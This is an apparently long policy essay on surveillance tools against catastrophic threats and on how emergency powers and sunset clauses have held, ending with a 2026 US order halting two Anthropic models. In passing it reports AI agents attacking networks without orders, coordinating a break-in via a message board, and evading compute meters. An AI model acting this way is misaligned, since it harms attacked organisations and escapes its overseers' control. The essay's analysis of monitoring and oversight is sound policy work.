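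The costs so far are modest for a state. In 2025 the observatory received $3.03 million to expand sequencing to three large runs a week, enough for roughly 75 samples at CASPER's usual depth. Speed is a bigger problem. The network's best time from taking a sample to warning local officials is seven days, and SecureBio thinks three would be possible with heavy investment. If cases doubled every three days, they would grow fivefold during a seven-day delay but only double during a three-day one. Frontier models already handle the clear-cut alarms, which has reduced human review by about 80%.

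Sewage monitoring can detect a pathogen only after it has begun to spread, but screening DNA orders can give an earlier warning. Many companies that make DNA already compare each order with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms. If part of an order matches, staff ask who the customer is and why they need it. A false alarm usually means a question to a laboratory, so screening can tolerate many more mistakes than a system that sends police to people's homes. But a customer might evade screening by splitting an order among several companies, making the DNA on their own machine, or using AI to design a sequence that does the same harm without resembling anything on the list.

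Organisations can detect computer attacks in a similar way by sharing network alerts. A hospital that finds an intruder shares the internet addresses the intruder used, the fingerprints of malicious files and the order of the intruder's actions. Other hospitals search their own logs for the same signs, so no central agency has to read everyone's traffic. An AI agent can change its address and rewrite its tools for each target, so descriptions of its behaviour are more useful than lists of addresses. Alerts also work only if a first victim notices the attack.

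| Method | What the authority learns | What it cannot learn | Who could quietly widen it | How others would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewage sequencing | Which pathogens are present in an area | Who is infected, if the area is large | The health agency or its laboratory | Published sampling sites, tests and data |
| DNA order screening | Which orders matched, and who placed them | The contents of other orders, if these stay with the companies | Whoever maintains the list | An unexplained rise in matches, or an outside audit of the list |
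| Network alerts | Signs of an intrusion, and who reported it | What passes over other owners' networks | Whoever issues alerts, by adding a newspaper's address, for example | Recipients can read and test each alert |

Sewage monitoring could easily be extended beyond pathogens. *Comparative Analysis of Viral Communities in Hospital, University and Urban Wastewater* notes that scientists have used sewage to detect medicines and illegal drugs since the late 1990s. The results can also be very specific. Downstream of an international airport, CASPER found a mumps virus that exactly matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States, probably from a recently vaccinated traveller. Such a finding identifies nobody when the sample covers a whole city, but a sampler outside one hostel or place of worship might come close to identifying individuals. A legal minimum number of residents per sampling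 point would prevent this, provided inspectors could check the published list of sites against the equipment in the sewers.

### Computation that reveals only an agreed answer

Some investigations need records about people. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes how to use such records while limiting what anyone learns from them. Its version of structured transparency, like the one Bostrom suggested for surveillance, enforces rules set in advance about who can know what, when they can know it and how they can use it. For example, a sniffer dog can alert its handler to explosives in a bag without revealing what else is inside.

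Ordinary data sharing makes it hard to enforce rules about how data is used. Anyone who receives a copy can use it for something else. Shared data usually reveals more than the recipient needs, as when a driving licence shown to prove someone's age also reveals their address. An overseer who checks for abuse has to see the data too, and could abuse it.

Private set intersection reduces these problems by finding the entries that several lists have in common without revealing the rest. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, apply it to an FBI investigation of bank robberies. The FBI obtained records of about 150,000 phones that had been near three banks when robbers struck, and found one phone that had been at all three. It caught a robber, but it also obtained the numbers of some 149,999 bystanders. Segal and colleagues propose a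 different procedure:

1. A repository stores the phone numbers under several layers of encryption, one for each participating agency, so that no agency can read them alone.
2. Each agency in turn removes its own layer and adds a new one with a temporary secret key.
3. The new layers always turn the same phone number into the same code, which the old ones did not. The agencies can now compare codes and count the matches.
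4. If there are far more matches than the warrant led them to expect, any agency can delete its temporary key and nobody can read the result. Otherwise they decrypt only the matches.

As a small example of the matching, suppose two agencies have secret keys 3 and 5, and each phone is a number from 1 to 22. To encrypt a number, an agency raises it to the power of its key, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. Phones 4, 9 and 13 were near the first bank, and phones 6, 9 and 17 were near the second.

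| Bank | Phone | After key 3 | After keys 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| First | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| First | 13 | 12 | 18 |
| Second | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Second | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| Second | 17 | 14 | 15 |

Only the code 6 appears for both banks. The agencies remove their layers from that code and recover phone 9, while the others stay encrypted. The agencies can go in either order, since (9³)⁵ and (9⁵)³ are the same number. A real system uses numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone could break this small example by trying every key.

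The agencies learn which phone was at every robbery and how many phones were on each list. As long as one agency keeps its key secret, they cannot identify the bystanders. The same method could find a customer account behind attacks on three hospitals.

A system that lets agencies search encrypted records for suspects, with the keys split among them, would be equally good at finding everyone who attended three protests. Encryption limits how many people a search exposes but doesn't ensure that the search is legitimate. The agencies could quietly widen the search by agreeing to broader warrants, or pool their keys and read everything. If they all answer to the same president, their separate keys offer little protection. A court or a body chosen by the opposition should therefore hold at least one key and keep its own record of every search. It could then publish the number of searches and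 matches, which would reveal a sudden rise without naming any suspect.

The technology is ready for some uses. The test with 150,000 entries took 10.5 minutes. In *Labeled Delegated PSI and its Applications in the Public Sector*, Verslype, Kerschbaum and colleagues (2025) built a larger system with a government body that links citizens' records for research. With three to seven organisations holding about 16.8 million records each, matching took between 5 and 16 minutes on rented cloud servers, so computing costs should rarely be an obstacle. The system can also withhold results until there are enough matches, which stops a researcher from singling out one person. A criminal investigation would instead need a maximum number of matches. Verslype and colleagues list the ability to re-identify people for law enforcement, under strict legal requirements, as a desirable option, but this could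 later let officials use a research system for policing.

Secure multi-party computation extends the idea from matching lists to other calculations. Three power companies might want to know how many intrusions they had in total without revealing their individual figures. Each splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. Every company then publishes the sum of the numbers it holds, and those three sums add up to the total. More complicated calculations require much more communication, and the technique cannot detect a company that enters a false figure.

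The National Research Council objected that privacy-preserving examination of identifiable records is "a contradiction in terms". It argued that without a nearly perfect profile of a terrorist, any search will bring innocent people to analysts' attention. The objection holds for vague searches. Even on encrypted records, the test with a 0.1% error rate would expose 100,000 innocent people. Private computation protects people who don't match, so it works best with an exact question, such as which phone was at all three banks.

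Encryption cannot restrain a state that collects the data in some other way. Barez, Friend and colleagues point out in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* that a government could still make people install cameras. They recommend public audit logs that journalists and campaigners could check, but consider the cryptographic tools for these still brittle. An audit log can record who searched for what without containing the data itself, so overseers can keep the log long after officials have deleted the data.

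### What AI chips could report

Monitoring the chips that train and run frontier models would involve far fewer people than monitoring phones. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, cite an estimate that high-end data centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. They describe several ways to monitor or restrict them:

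- Compute accounting. A meter counts the chip's operations. The chip signs the count with a secret key, and a regulator uses a matching public key to check that the report is genuine.
- Cluster limits. Each chip communicates at high speed only with an approved group, or with no more than a set number of others, which makes it harder to assemble enough chips for a large training run.
- Location checks. A server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most about 200 km away. Its owner can delay the reply to make it seem farther away, but not speed it up to make it seem nearer.
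- Offline licences. The chip stops working after a certain amount of computation unless its owner obtains a new licence.

These measures could detect the training of a new frontier model better than they could detect an attack. A former US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each averaging 400 trillion operations a second, would take about a month to reach that total, which would be difficult to hide from working meters. But the Astra models needed so little computing to break into AISI's hardened network that a meter could not distinguish the attack from ordinary use. A small group running an open-weight model would probably go unnoticed.

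With a simple meter, the authority would learn how much computation took place, and perhaps where and on how many connected chips, but not the model's prompts, training data or parameters. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss more detailed checks, in which a protected part of the chip proves that a developer ran a safety test or left out dangerous data. These checks provide more useful information, but each one makes it easier to add another check on what the owner is doing.

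The regulator could ask for more detailed reports, or the manufacturer could add them through a software update. A regulator that issued licences could also refuse one to a critic. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could increase government surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. The chip could send its reports through the owner's equipment in a form the owner can read, which would reveal any new item unless the chip also sent data through a hidden channel. Independent laboratories could check that software updates match their published code.

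Requiring several keyholders would make it harder to abuse the power to change a limit or stop a chip. Buterin's proposed pause relies on three international bodies, and other designs could require any three of five keyholders. If each keyholder independently had a 10% chance of coming under a government's control, that government would have a 10% chance of controlling a single-key system, about a 0.9% chance of controlling a three-of-five system, and a 0.001% chance of controlling a system that needed all five. But if each keyholder also had a 10% chance of being unavailable in a crisis, the system that needed all five would fail about 41% of the time, compared with 0.9% for three of five. These advantages disappear if one minister appoints all five keyholders, or if the manufacturer can replace their keys with an update.

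Chip monitoring is much less mature than sewage sequencing or private set intersection. Some of the technology exists, such as the encryption hardware in Nvidia's H100 chip, and software updates might add other parts to existing chips. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against physical tampering, privacy, cost and the time needed for production as unsolved problems. A developer could also divide training among several data centres so that no single centre reported a large training run. As methods for training across distant sites improve, limits on how many chips can connect will become less effective.

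### When investigators need the content

None of these methods reliably shows what a person intends. An order for a dangerous sequence might come from a vaccine researcher, and someone probing a hospital's network might be a security tester. Messages can reveal the target, the date and the other people involved, and they may be the only evidence that justifies an arrest before an attack. But end-to-end encryption prevents the company carrying them from reading them, so a valid warrant served on that company may produce nothing useful. This is the best argument for giving investigators a way to read encrypted messages.

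In 2024, an EU expert group on access to data for law enforcement made 42 recommendations. Barez and colleagues say these amount to reviving mass data retention and creating state back doors into encryption. They note that hundreds of academics and technical experts have criticised data retention and the scanning of messages on people's own devices. Scanning everyone's messages would bring back the problem of 100,000 false alarms. A back door into everyone's phone would be a flaw that attackers could find, and AI is making them better at finding flaws.

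Investigators can read one suspect's messages without either measure. With a court's permission, they can seize the suspect's phone, break into it remotely, or persuade someone in the conversation to cooperate. Segal and colleagues take a similar position. Their protocols cover records that companies already hold, and they explicitly reject back doors in personal devices. Investigators limited to these methods will sometimes fail or arrive too late.

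Breaking into phones is dangerous because it gives the state a reason to keep software flaws secret instead of having them fixed. The practice has stayed targeted partly because it takes skilled people a lot of time. AI could reduce that work enough for the state to break into the phones of thousands of suspects at once, so the law should limit the number of targets and require separate evidence for each.

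When AI agents attack without orders, the most useful content is often in their developer's logs. Investigators from METR and Redwood used the messages and reasoning of OpenAI's agents to learn how the agents had coordinated. Reading the logs of an internal test doesn't intrude on anyone's private conversations, so a state can reasonably demand them soon after an attack. Logs of a public service also contain what customers wrote, so officials should need a warrant to read them.

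## Constitutional rules for temporary power and how they have held

A warrant protects people when officials have time to ask a judge, but they may not have time in the first hours of a large attack. A government may then turn to an emergency power, which lets it act outside ordinary legal limits for the length of the crisis. Republics have tried to keep such powers temporary since ancient Rome, with very uneven results.

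### The Roman dictatorship

Rome normally shared its highest office between two consuls, either of whom could block the other. In a crisis the Senate would ask a consul to name a dictator, who had no equal colleague to stop him. The consul gave him a specific task, such as fighting a war or holding an election. He had to resign when he finished it or after six months, whichever came first. Livy's history of Rome tells how Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC to rescue a trapped army and resigned about two weeks later. Much of the story is probably legend, but for about three centuries dictators did give up the office.

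Machiavelli admired the Roman dictatorship. In his *Discourses on Livy*, he argued that a republic with no lawful way to act quickly must either break its own laws or perish, and that the office did Rome no harm as long as others appointed the dictator.

Sulla revived the dictatorship in 82 BC, after winning a civil war and capturing Rome. Nobody had held a regular dictatorship for 120 years. A new law made him dictator with no time limit, to write laws and reorganise the state. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. He resigned a few years later. Julius Caesar held his first dictatorship for eleven days in 49 BC. He became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life in early 44 BC, shortly before a group of senators killed him. Mark Antony then passed a law abolishing the office.

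Sulla and Caesar commanded armies that were more loyal to them than to the republic, so nobody could have enforced the Roman dictatorship's six-month limit on them, however well it was drafted. A time limit works only if soldiers and officials stop obeying the leader once it has passed, and an automated force might continue to obey.

### Who decides that an emergency exists

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, thought legal limits of this kind were an illusion. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. No law can list every danger in advance or specify what each will require. When something unforeseen happens, somebody must judge whether the normal rules still apply, and Schmitt concluded that this person stands above the law, regardless of the constitution.

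Carl Schmitt was right that laws cannot foresee every danger. No legislator would have written a statute about 1,200 AI agents using a message board to organise a break-in. But Schmitt gave the whole decision about emergencies to the sovereign, and it can instead be divided, with one body deciding that an emergency exists and another using the powers that follow. John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino make this point in *The Law of the Exception* (2004), using Rome as their model because the dictator did not decide whether Rome needed one. A legislature that gains no power by declaring an emergency has less reason to invent one, and a different majority, or a court, can decide when it ends.

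Schmitt could answer that whoever commands the troops can ignore all these bodies, as Sulla and Caesar did. That is a good reason to worry about who controls the army, but it doesn't show that law is useless against a government whose soldiers and officials still obey the law.

In practice, the body declaring the emergency may depend on the executive for its facts. After a cyberattack, most of the evidence about who did it will come from the agencies that want the new powers.

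### Ackerman's rising majorities

The best-known modern design is in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), which the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He expected technology to keep making it easier for small groups to cause devastation, for example with a biotoxin in the water supply. He feared that each attack would lead to more repressive laws, until little freedom remained after four or five attacks.

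Ackerman thought that neither war nor crime was the right legal category for terrorist attacks. Wars between states end with a surrender or a treaty, but a war on terrorism could go on for ever, and anyone might be a suspect. Ordinary criminal law might do too little to calm a frightened public or prevent a second strike. He therefore proposed a short state of emergency in which the state could detain people on less evidence than usual, with each renewal harder to obtain than the last.

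In a shorter version for The American Prospect, the president may act alone for a week or two while Congress considers the matter. A simple majority of both houses can then continue the emergency for two months. Each later two-month extension needs a larger majority. The table assumes that every member votes.

| Time since Congress first approved | Share needed to continue | Votes that end it in a chamber of 100 | Votes that end it in a chamber of 435 |
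|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | More than 50% | 50 | 218 |
| 2 months | 60% | 41 | 175 |
| 4 months | 70% | 31 | 131 |
| 6 months, and every 2 months after | 80% | 21 | 88 |

At the last stage, the emergency would end even if senators voted 79 to 21 to continue it. Since both houses must agree, 21 senators or 88 representatives could end it by voting against it. Each major American party usually has that many members, so a president could not keep an emergency going much beyond six months without the opposition's help. Ackerman says he is not committed to the exact figures.

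He expects the rule to affect behaviour long before the threshold reaches 80%. A president who will soon need his opponents' votes has a reason to use his powers carefully. Legislators who voted for the emergency at first can vote against it later without looking weak. A president also could not escape the 80% requirement by letting an emergency lapse and declaring another the next day, because the threshold for a new one falls gradually, over as many months as it took to rise.

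The rule also gives a president more reason to hide his mistakes, since he needs support from people who would be glad to expose them. Ackerman would therefore give the opposition a majority on the oversight committees. The governing party would pick the chair from three opposition nominees. The executive would have to show these committees every document immediately. The committees would report to their fellow legislators before each vote, in secret session if necessary. An inquest would publish its findings within a year of the emergency's end.

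Ackerman prefers this to the European rules of the time. The French president could declare and maintain an emergency alone. Germany required parliamentary consent, but its "state of defence" then continued until both houses voted to end it. Poland allowed 90 days and a single extension of 60. Ackerman admires Poland's concern with ending emergencies but thinks an absolute limit is dangerous, because a government still under attack on day 151 would have to give up its emergency powers or break the law.

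Some of Ackerman's critics objected to having a separate emergency regime at all. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, attacked the idea that a country must set aside its constitution to save itself. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, argued that Ackerman had neglected the moral question of whether the state may lock up people it has no good reason to suspect. A 90% vote does not make such detention fair, and foreigners, who are often the first to be detained, cannot vote.

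Large majorities are also easier to obtain after an attack than Ackerman hoped. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. The National Assembly extended it by 551 votes to 6 that month, and by 489 to 26 in July 2016, days after an attack in Nice. Both votes would have met an 80% requirement, though members might have voted differently if a minority could have blocked the extension. Ackerman accepts that repeated devastating attacks could keep a state of emergency in force.

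Ackerman's rule protects least where one party dominates. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament voted 137 to 53 to let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree during the pandemic, with no end date. The votes in favor, almost all from the governing coalition, were 72% of those cast, which would have met Ackerman's requirement for the first six months. Where the parties are evenly matched, 21 senators could demand something unrelated in return for extending emergency powers that the country still needed.

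### Breaking the law openly, or trusting the executive

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Oren Gross argues that powers written for a crisis spread into ordinary law, and that judges who approve a desperate measure set a precedent for less desperate ones. He would instead keep the ordinary law unchanged. An official who believes that only an illegal act can prevent a catastrophe may commit it, but must then publicly admit what he did and why. The public and its representatives can ratify the act, for example by passing an indemnity law, or they can prosecute him and vote out his superiors. Since he cannot know beforehand which they will do, he has a strong reason to break the law only when the danger is very great.

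The proposal depends on officials admitting that they broke the law, and they often have good reasons not to. After September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act required. *The New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005. Congress passed a temporary law in 2007 and a longer-lasting one in 2008, which also shielded from lawsuits the telephone companies that had helped. Congress had in a sense ratified the programme, but only after a leak exposed it, four years after it began. A frightened public may also ratify almost any measure against an unpopular minority.

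Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), argue that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive in an emergency. They see security and liberty as goods that a government must trade off, so a greater threat justifies giving up some liberty. They argue that the executive has the most information and can act fastest, and that nothing in judges' training helps them strike a better balance. They accept that governments make mistakes in emergencies, but doubt that these mistakes are more common than at other times or that judges would correct them. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they add that elections and public opinion restrain presidents far more than statutes do.

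Better information helps only if the executive uses it honestly. In 1942 the US government began removing about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, from the West Coast. The Supreme Court deferred to the government's judgement in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). In 2011 the acting solicitor general acknowledged that government lawyers had not told the Court about a naval intelligence report that found only a small share of Japanese Americans dangerous. Posner and Vermeule could fairly reply that judges did not help in 1944 either, but this strengthens the case for showing the documents to the president's political opponents, who have more reason than judges to look for mistakes. Voters also need to hear about abuses before they can punish them.

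### The US National Emergencies Act

Goitein (2025) points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that American presidents get most of their emergency powers from Congress, not from the Constitution. In the 1970s Congress found that emergencies dating back to 1933 were still in force, and in 1976 it passed the National Emergencies Act to control them. According to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, the Act requires a president to announce an emergency publicly, ends it after a year by default and gives Congress a way to overturn it.

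The U.S. president can renew a declared emergency himself every year. The law has never defined an emergency, and declaring one can give him access to about 150 powers, according to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*.

The Act originally let simple majorities of both houses end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. This made the concurrent resolution useless for ending emergencies, and in 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. As a result, 34 senators who side with the president can preserve an emergency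 indefinitely, whereas Ackerman's rule would let 21 senators end a long one.

The change decided the outcome in 2019, after President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. The House voted to end it by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Under the original Act, those two votes would have ended the emergency. Congress has since ended the Covid-19 emergency by joint resolution, in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

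The number of emergencies now running is hard to establish. The Preamble gives 48 in its title, while the journalist Becky Little (2025) put the number at around 40 in January 2025. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) suggests why counts differ. A second Iran emergency, from 1980, appears never to have been ended or renewed. Another lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, then continued. The oldest, which President Carter declared during the Iran hostage crisis of 1979, was renewed again in November 2025.

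Most of the earlier emergencies on the same list have ended, but Congress ended none of them. Of the 33 declared up to 14 September 2001, 23 are over, nine are still in force, and the status of the one from 1980 is unclear. Presidents revoked 22 and let one expire, in several cases only after declaring a new emergency that covered the same subject. All but two of the 33 involved the law that presidents use for economic sanctions. Most therefore froze foreigners' property or restricted trade, so they are weak evidence that emergencies take away liberty at home.

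The emergency declared after 11 September is more troubling, because it expanded the president's power to mobilise troops. Julie Myers Wood, who worked on the related sanctions at the Treasury, writes that nobody decided the framework should be permanent, but letting it lapse was unthinkable, so "it became permanent anyway" (quoted in Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). Presidents are also declaring new emergencies more often. They declared about seven per four-year term from 1981 until Trump's second term, when he declared that many in his first month, according to a *New York Times* analysis in The Spokesman-Review.

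Judges have limited what an emergency declaration allows. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the sanctions law does not authorise tariffs. It did not need to decide whether the emergencies Trump had declared were real, the question judges are least willing to answer.

Under *Chadha*, Congress cannot end an emergency by majority vote against the president's wishes, but it can pass a law under which every emergency ends unless Congress approves it. A president who wanted to continue an emergency would then need a majority in Congress. The legal scholars Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver propose short deadlines and congressional approval along these lines, together with closer review by judges, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). However, the president could also veto a law that made these changes.

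### Surveillance laws that expire

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed weeks after the September 2001 attacks, let investigators demand business records and would expire unless Congress voted to renew it. The National Security Agency used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, which the public learned only when Edward Snowden leaked a court order in 2013. A federal oversight board then found no case in which the bulk collection had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and let the rest of the section lapse in March 2020, although investigations already under way could continue to use it. The sunset clause did end the power, but only after more than 18 years, a leak and evidence that the bulk collection was of little use.

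Section 702 of FISA, part of the 2008 law that followed the Bush programme, has been harder to end. It lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target. Americans who write to those foreigners appear in the data, and the FBI can search it for them. Congress renewed the section in 2012, 2018 and 2024. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026) counts 56 changes in the 2024 renewal.

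In April 2026 the House rejected a five-year renewal of section 702 and then an 18-month one, and Congress extended the law only to the end of the month (Michigan Public, 2026). A further extension ran to 12 June. On 11 June the House rejected another extension by 218 votes to 198, partly because Democrats objected to the acting director of national intelligence, and the law lapsed for the first time since 2008.

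Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain valid until they expire, and that in March the surveillance court reportedly approved a year of collection. The agencies can therefore continue collecting until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law ended. In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

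A grace period keeps an investigation from ending abruptly because of an unrelated dispute in Congress. But it also lets an agency obtain a year's authority shortly before the law expires and keep using it afterwards. Once that authority runs out, the agencies would generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In June, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to authorise surveillance that the lapse had cut off. If a president can replace an expired statute with his own order, a sunset clause works only when the president chooses to respect it.

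Congress is also deciding on renewal without evidence it should have. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the court's March opinion criticised tools that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approval and records. The government had to publish the opinion or a summary by 13 September but had not done so by late October. Ackerman's rule on documents addresses this problem, though his opposition-led committees would be more useful if they could also publish the findings.

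The deadline has nonetheless given reformers some leverage. Their main demand is that the FBI obtain a warrant before it searches for Americans' data. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes an effort to renew the programme before a new Democratic majority takes its seats. That majority would probably reform it. Attaching renewal to the annual defence bill, as the effort proposes, would force members to accept the surveillance or vote against the whole defence budget. Congress had not settled the matter by early December. A sunset clause is much stronger if the law also requires a separate vote on each renewal.

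### Limits that American states adopted after Covid-19

During the pandemic, state governors used emergency powers over daily life far more than presidents did, and several states then restricted those powers. In October 2020 the Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that, according to the Cato Institute, had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Three days later the state's health department issued new rules on masks and gatherings under a separate public health law. To be effective, a limit on emergency power needs to cover the other statutes that officials could use for the same purpose.

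In June 2020 Pennsylvania's legislature voted to end the governor's Covid emergency. The state's supreme court held that the resolution had to go to the governor, who could veto it, much as *Chadha* had required Congress to send such resolutions to the president. In May 2021 voters amended the state constitution so that an emergency declaration lapses after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and a simple majority can end one without the governor's consent. Lawmakers ended the Covid emergency the next month.

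Pennsylvania could do this because its voters can amend their constitution by a simple majority, once the legislature has passed the amendment in two successive sessions. Amending the US Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The Cato Institute complains that legislatures in Kentucky, Ohio and elsewhere passed reforms only after governors had used the powers, which made the reforms needlessly partisan.

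### What happens to democracies under emergency rule

Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59% more likely to erode while a state of emergency was in force. In the version they later published in *Comparative Politics*, the increase is 75%. These increases are relative, so if 4% of democracies eroded in an ordinary year, a 59% increase would mean that about 6.4% did so under an emergency, and most emergencies would still pass without lasting harm.

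The result doesn't prove that emergencies cause the decline. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever because it may be a symptom of a democracy's illness and may also make that illness worse. Some leaders declare emergencies because they already intend to dismantle democracy. Civil unrest might also cause both the emergency and the decline.

To illustrate how large this effect could be, suppose that fragile democracies erode in 10% of years and sturdy ones in 2%, with or without an emergency, but that fragile ones declare emergencies more often.

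| Type of democracy | Years under emergency | Erosions | Years without emergency | Erosions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 1,200 | 120 | 1,800 | 180 |
| Sturdy | 1,050 | 21 | 5,950 | 119 |
| Total | 2,250 | 141 (6.3%) | 7,750 | 299 (3.9%) |

In this example, democracies are about 62% more likely to erode under an emergency, even though the emergencies themselves cause no harm. Researchers can correct for fragility only to the extent that they can measure it, and a leader's intentions are very hard to measure.

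Hungary fits the idea that an emergency is partly a symptom, since the Israel Democracy Institute dates the country's rapid turn towards autocracy to 2010, a decade before the pandemic decree. Turkey is better evidence that an emergency can speed up the damage. After a failed coup in July 2016, the government ruled under an emergency for two years, dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and held a referendum that greatly increased the president's powers. Parliament renewed the emergency seven times, for three months each time, so frequent votes by simple majority offered no protection while the president's supporters controlled the chamber.

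Formal emergencies may also be only a small part of the problem. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism may weaken a democracy less through emergency powers than through the growth of a repressive state apparatus and populist politics. In India, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, a long series of presidential orders amounted to undeclared rule by decree. Strict rules for declared emergencies could encourage governments to avoid declaring them.

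About nine in ten constitutions contain rules, called emergency constitutions, on who may declare an emergency and what it allows. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared countries after natural disasters, accounting for each disaster's severity. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency, and basic human rights suffered more where emergencies were easier to declare.

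The researchers had not expected to find more deaths from natural disasters where constitutions give the executive more emergency power. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for increasing their power. Natural disasters are useful to study because governments can't cause them to justify declaring an emergency. But countries do choose their constitutions, and a country with weak institutions may both give its president sweeping powers and build unsafe houses. The study is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that more executive power saves lives than for the claim that it causes deaths. Human attackers also differ from natural disasters because they react to what a government does, so speed and secrecy may be more useful against them.

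### Whether emergency powers ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that crises have a ratchet effect on the US government, which grew during wars and the Depression and shrank when they ended, but never to the size it would otherwise have been. Civil libertarians make a similar argument that rights restricted in a crisis are not fully restored, because new agencies hire people who defend their jobs, courts set precedents, and the public gets used to measures that once shocked it. Michael McConnell, a former federal judge, argues in *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five* (City Journal, 2026) that executive power grew after September 2001 and has only expanded since.

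Posner and Vermeule reject the ratchet thesis in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), arguing that its supporters rarely explain why a public that accepted a restriction in a crisis could not demand its removal afterwards. The historical record also counts against a general ratchet. Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention, ended after the Civil War. The government closed the camps for Japanese Americans, and the courts now protect speech that sent people to prison during the First World War. If every emergency had left Americans permanently less free, they would have far fewer rights today than in 1800. Posner and Vermeule add that a power may survive because it proved useful, since a country can learn from an attack.

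Emergencies do not generally reduce rights permanently, but some powers expand in an emergency and do not fully contract afterwards. A detention camp is expensive, its prisoners have families who protest, and closing it ends most of the power. A surveillance programme costs less for each person it affects, few of those people know about it, and much of the capability can remain after the law that authorised it expires. France let its state of emergency expire in November 2017, but only after parliament had written weaker versions of several emergency powers, including house searches and restrictions on suspects' movements, into ordinary law. That law had its own sunset clause, which parliament extended and then removed in 2021.

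Who must act to renew a power also matters. The emergency declared in September 2001 needs only the president's signature each year, and it has lasted 25 years. Section 215, enacted that autumn, needed a vote of Congress to continue and has since lapsed. Section 702 also needed votes, but it lasted 18 years before lapsing. Requiring a vote therefore doesn't guarantee that a power will end soon, but it gives opponents repeated chances to end it.

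France's experience is harder to judge. Parliament debated the powers openly and narrowed them before making them permanent, which could be the kind of learning Posner and Vermeule have in mind. It could also be what Ackerman feared, a country growing used to measures it would once have refused. One way to tell would be to let the emergency powers lapse completely for some months, publish what they had achieved, and only then vote on whether to bring any back.

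## The US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026

In June 2026 the United States had no law written for stopping an AI model in an emergency. When officials decided to stop two of Anthropic's models, they issued an order under export controls, which governments normally use to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide within hours, and the government lifted the order less than three weeks later.

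### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for defenders, while Fable 5 was for the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check conversations with Fable 5 for dangerous requests, such as those about hacking or biology. When a classifier finds one, it blocks Fable's answer, and in most cases the less powerful Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Fortune (2026).

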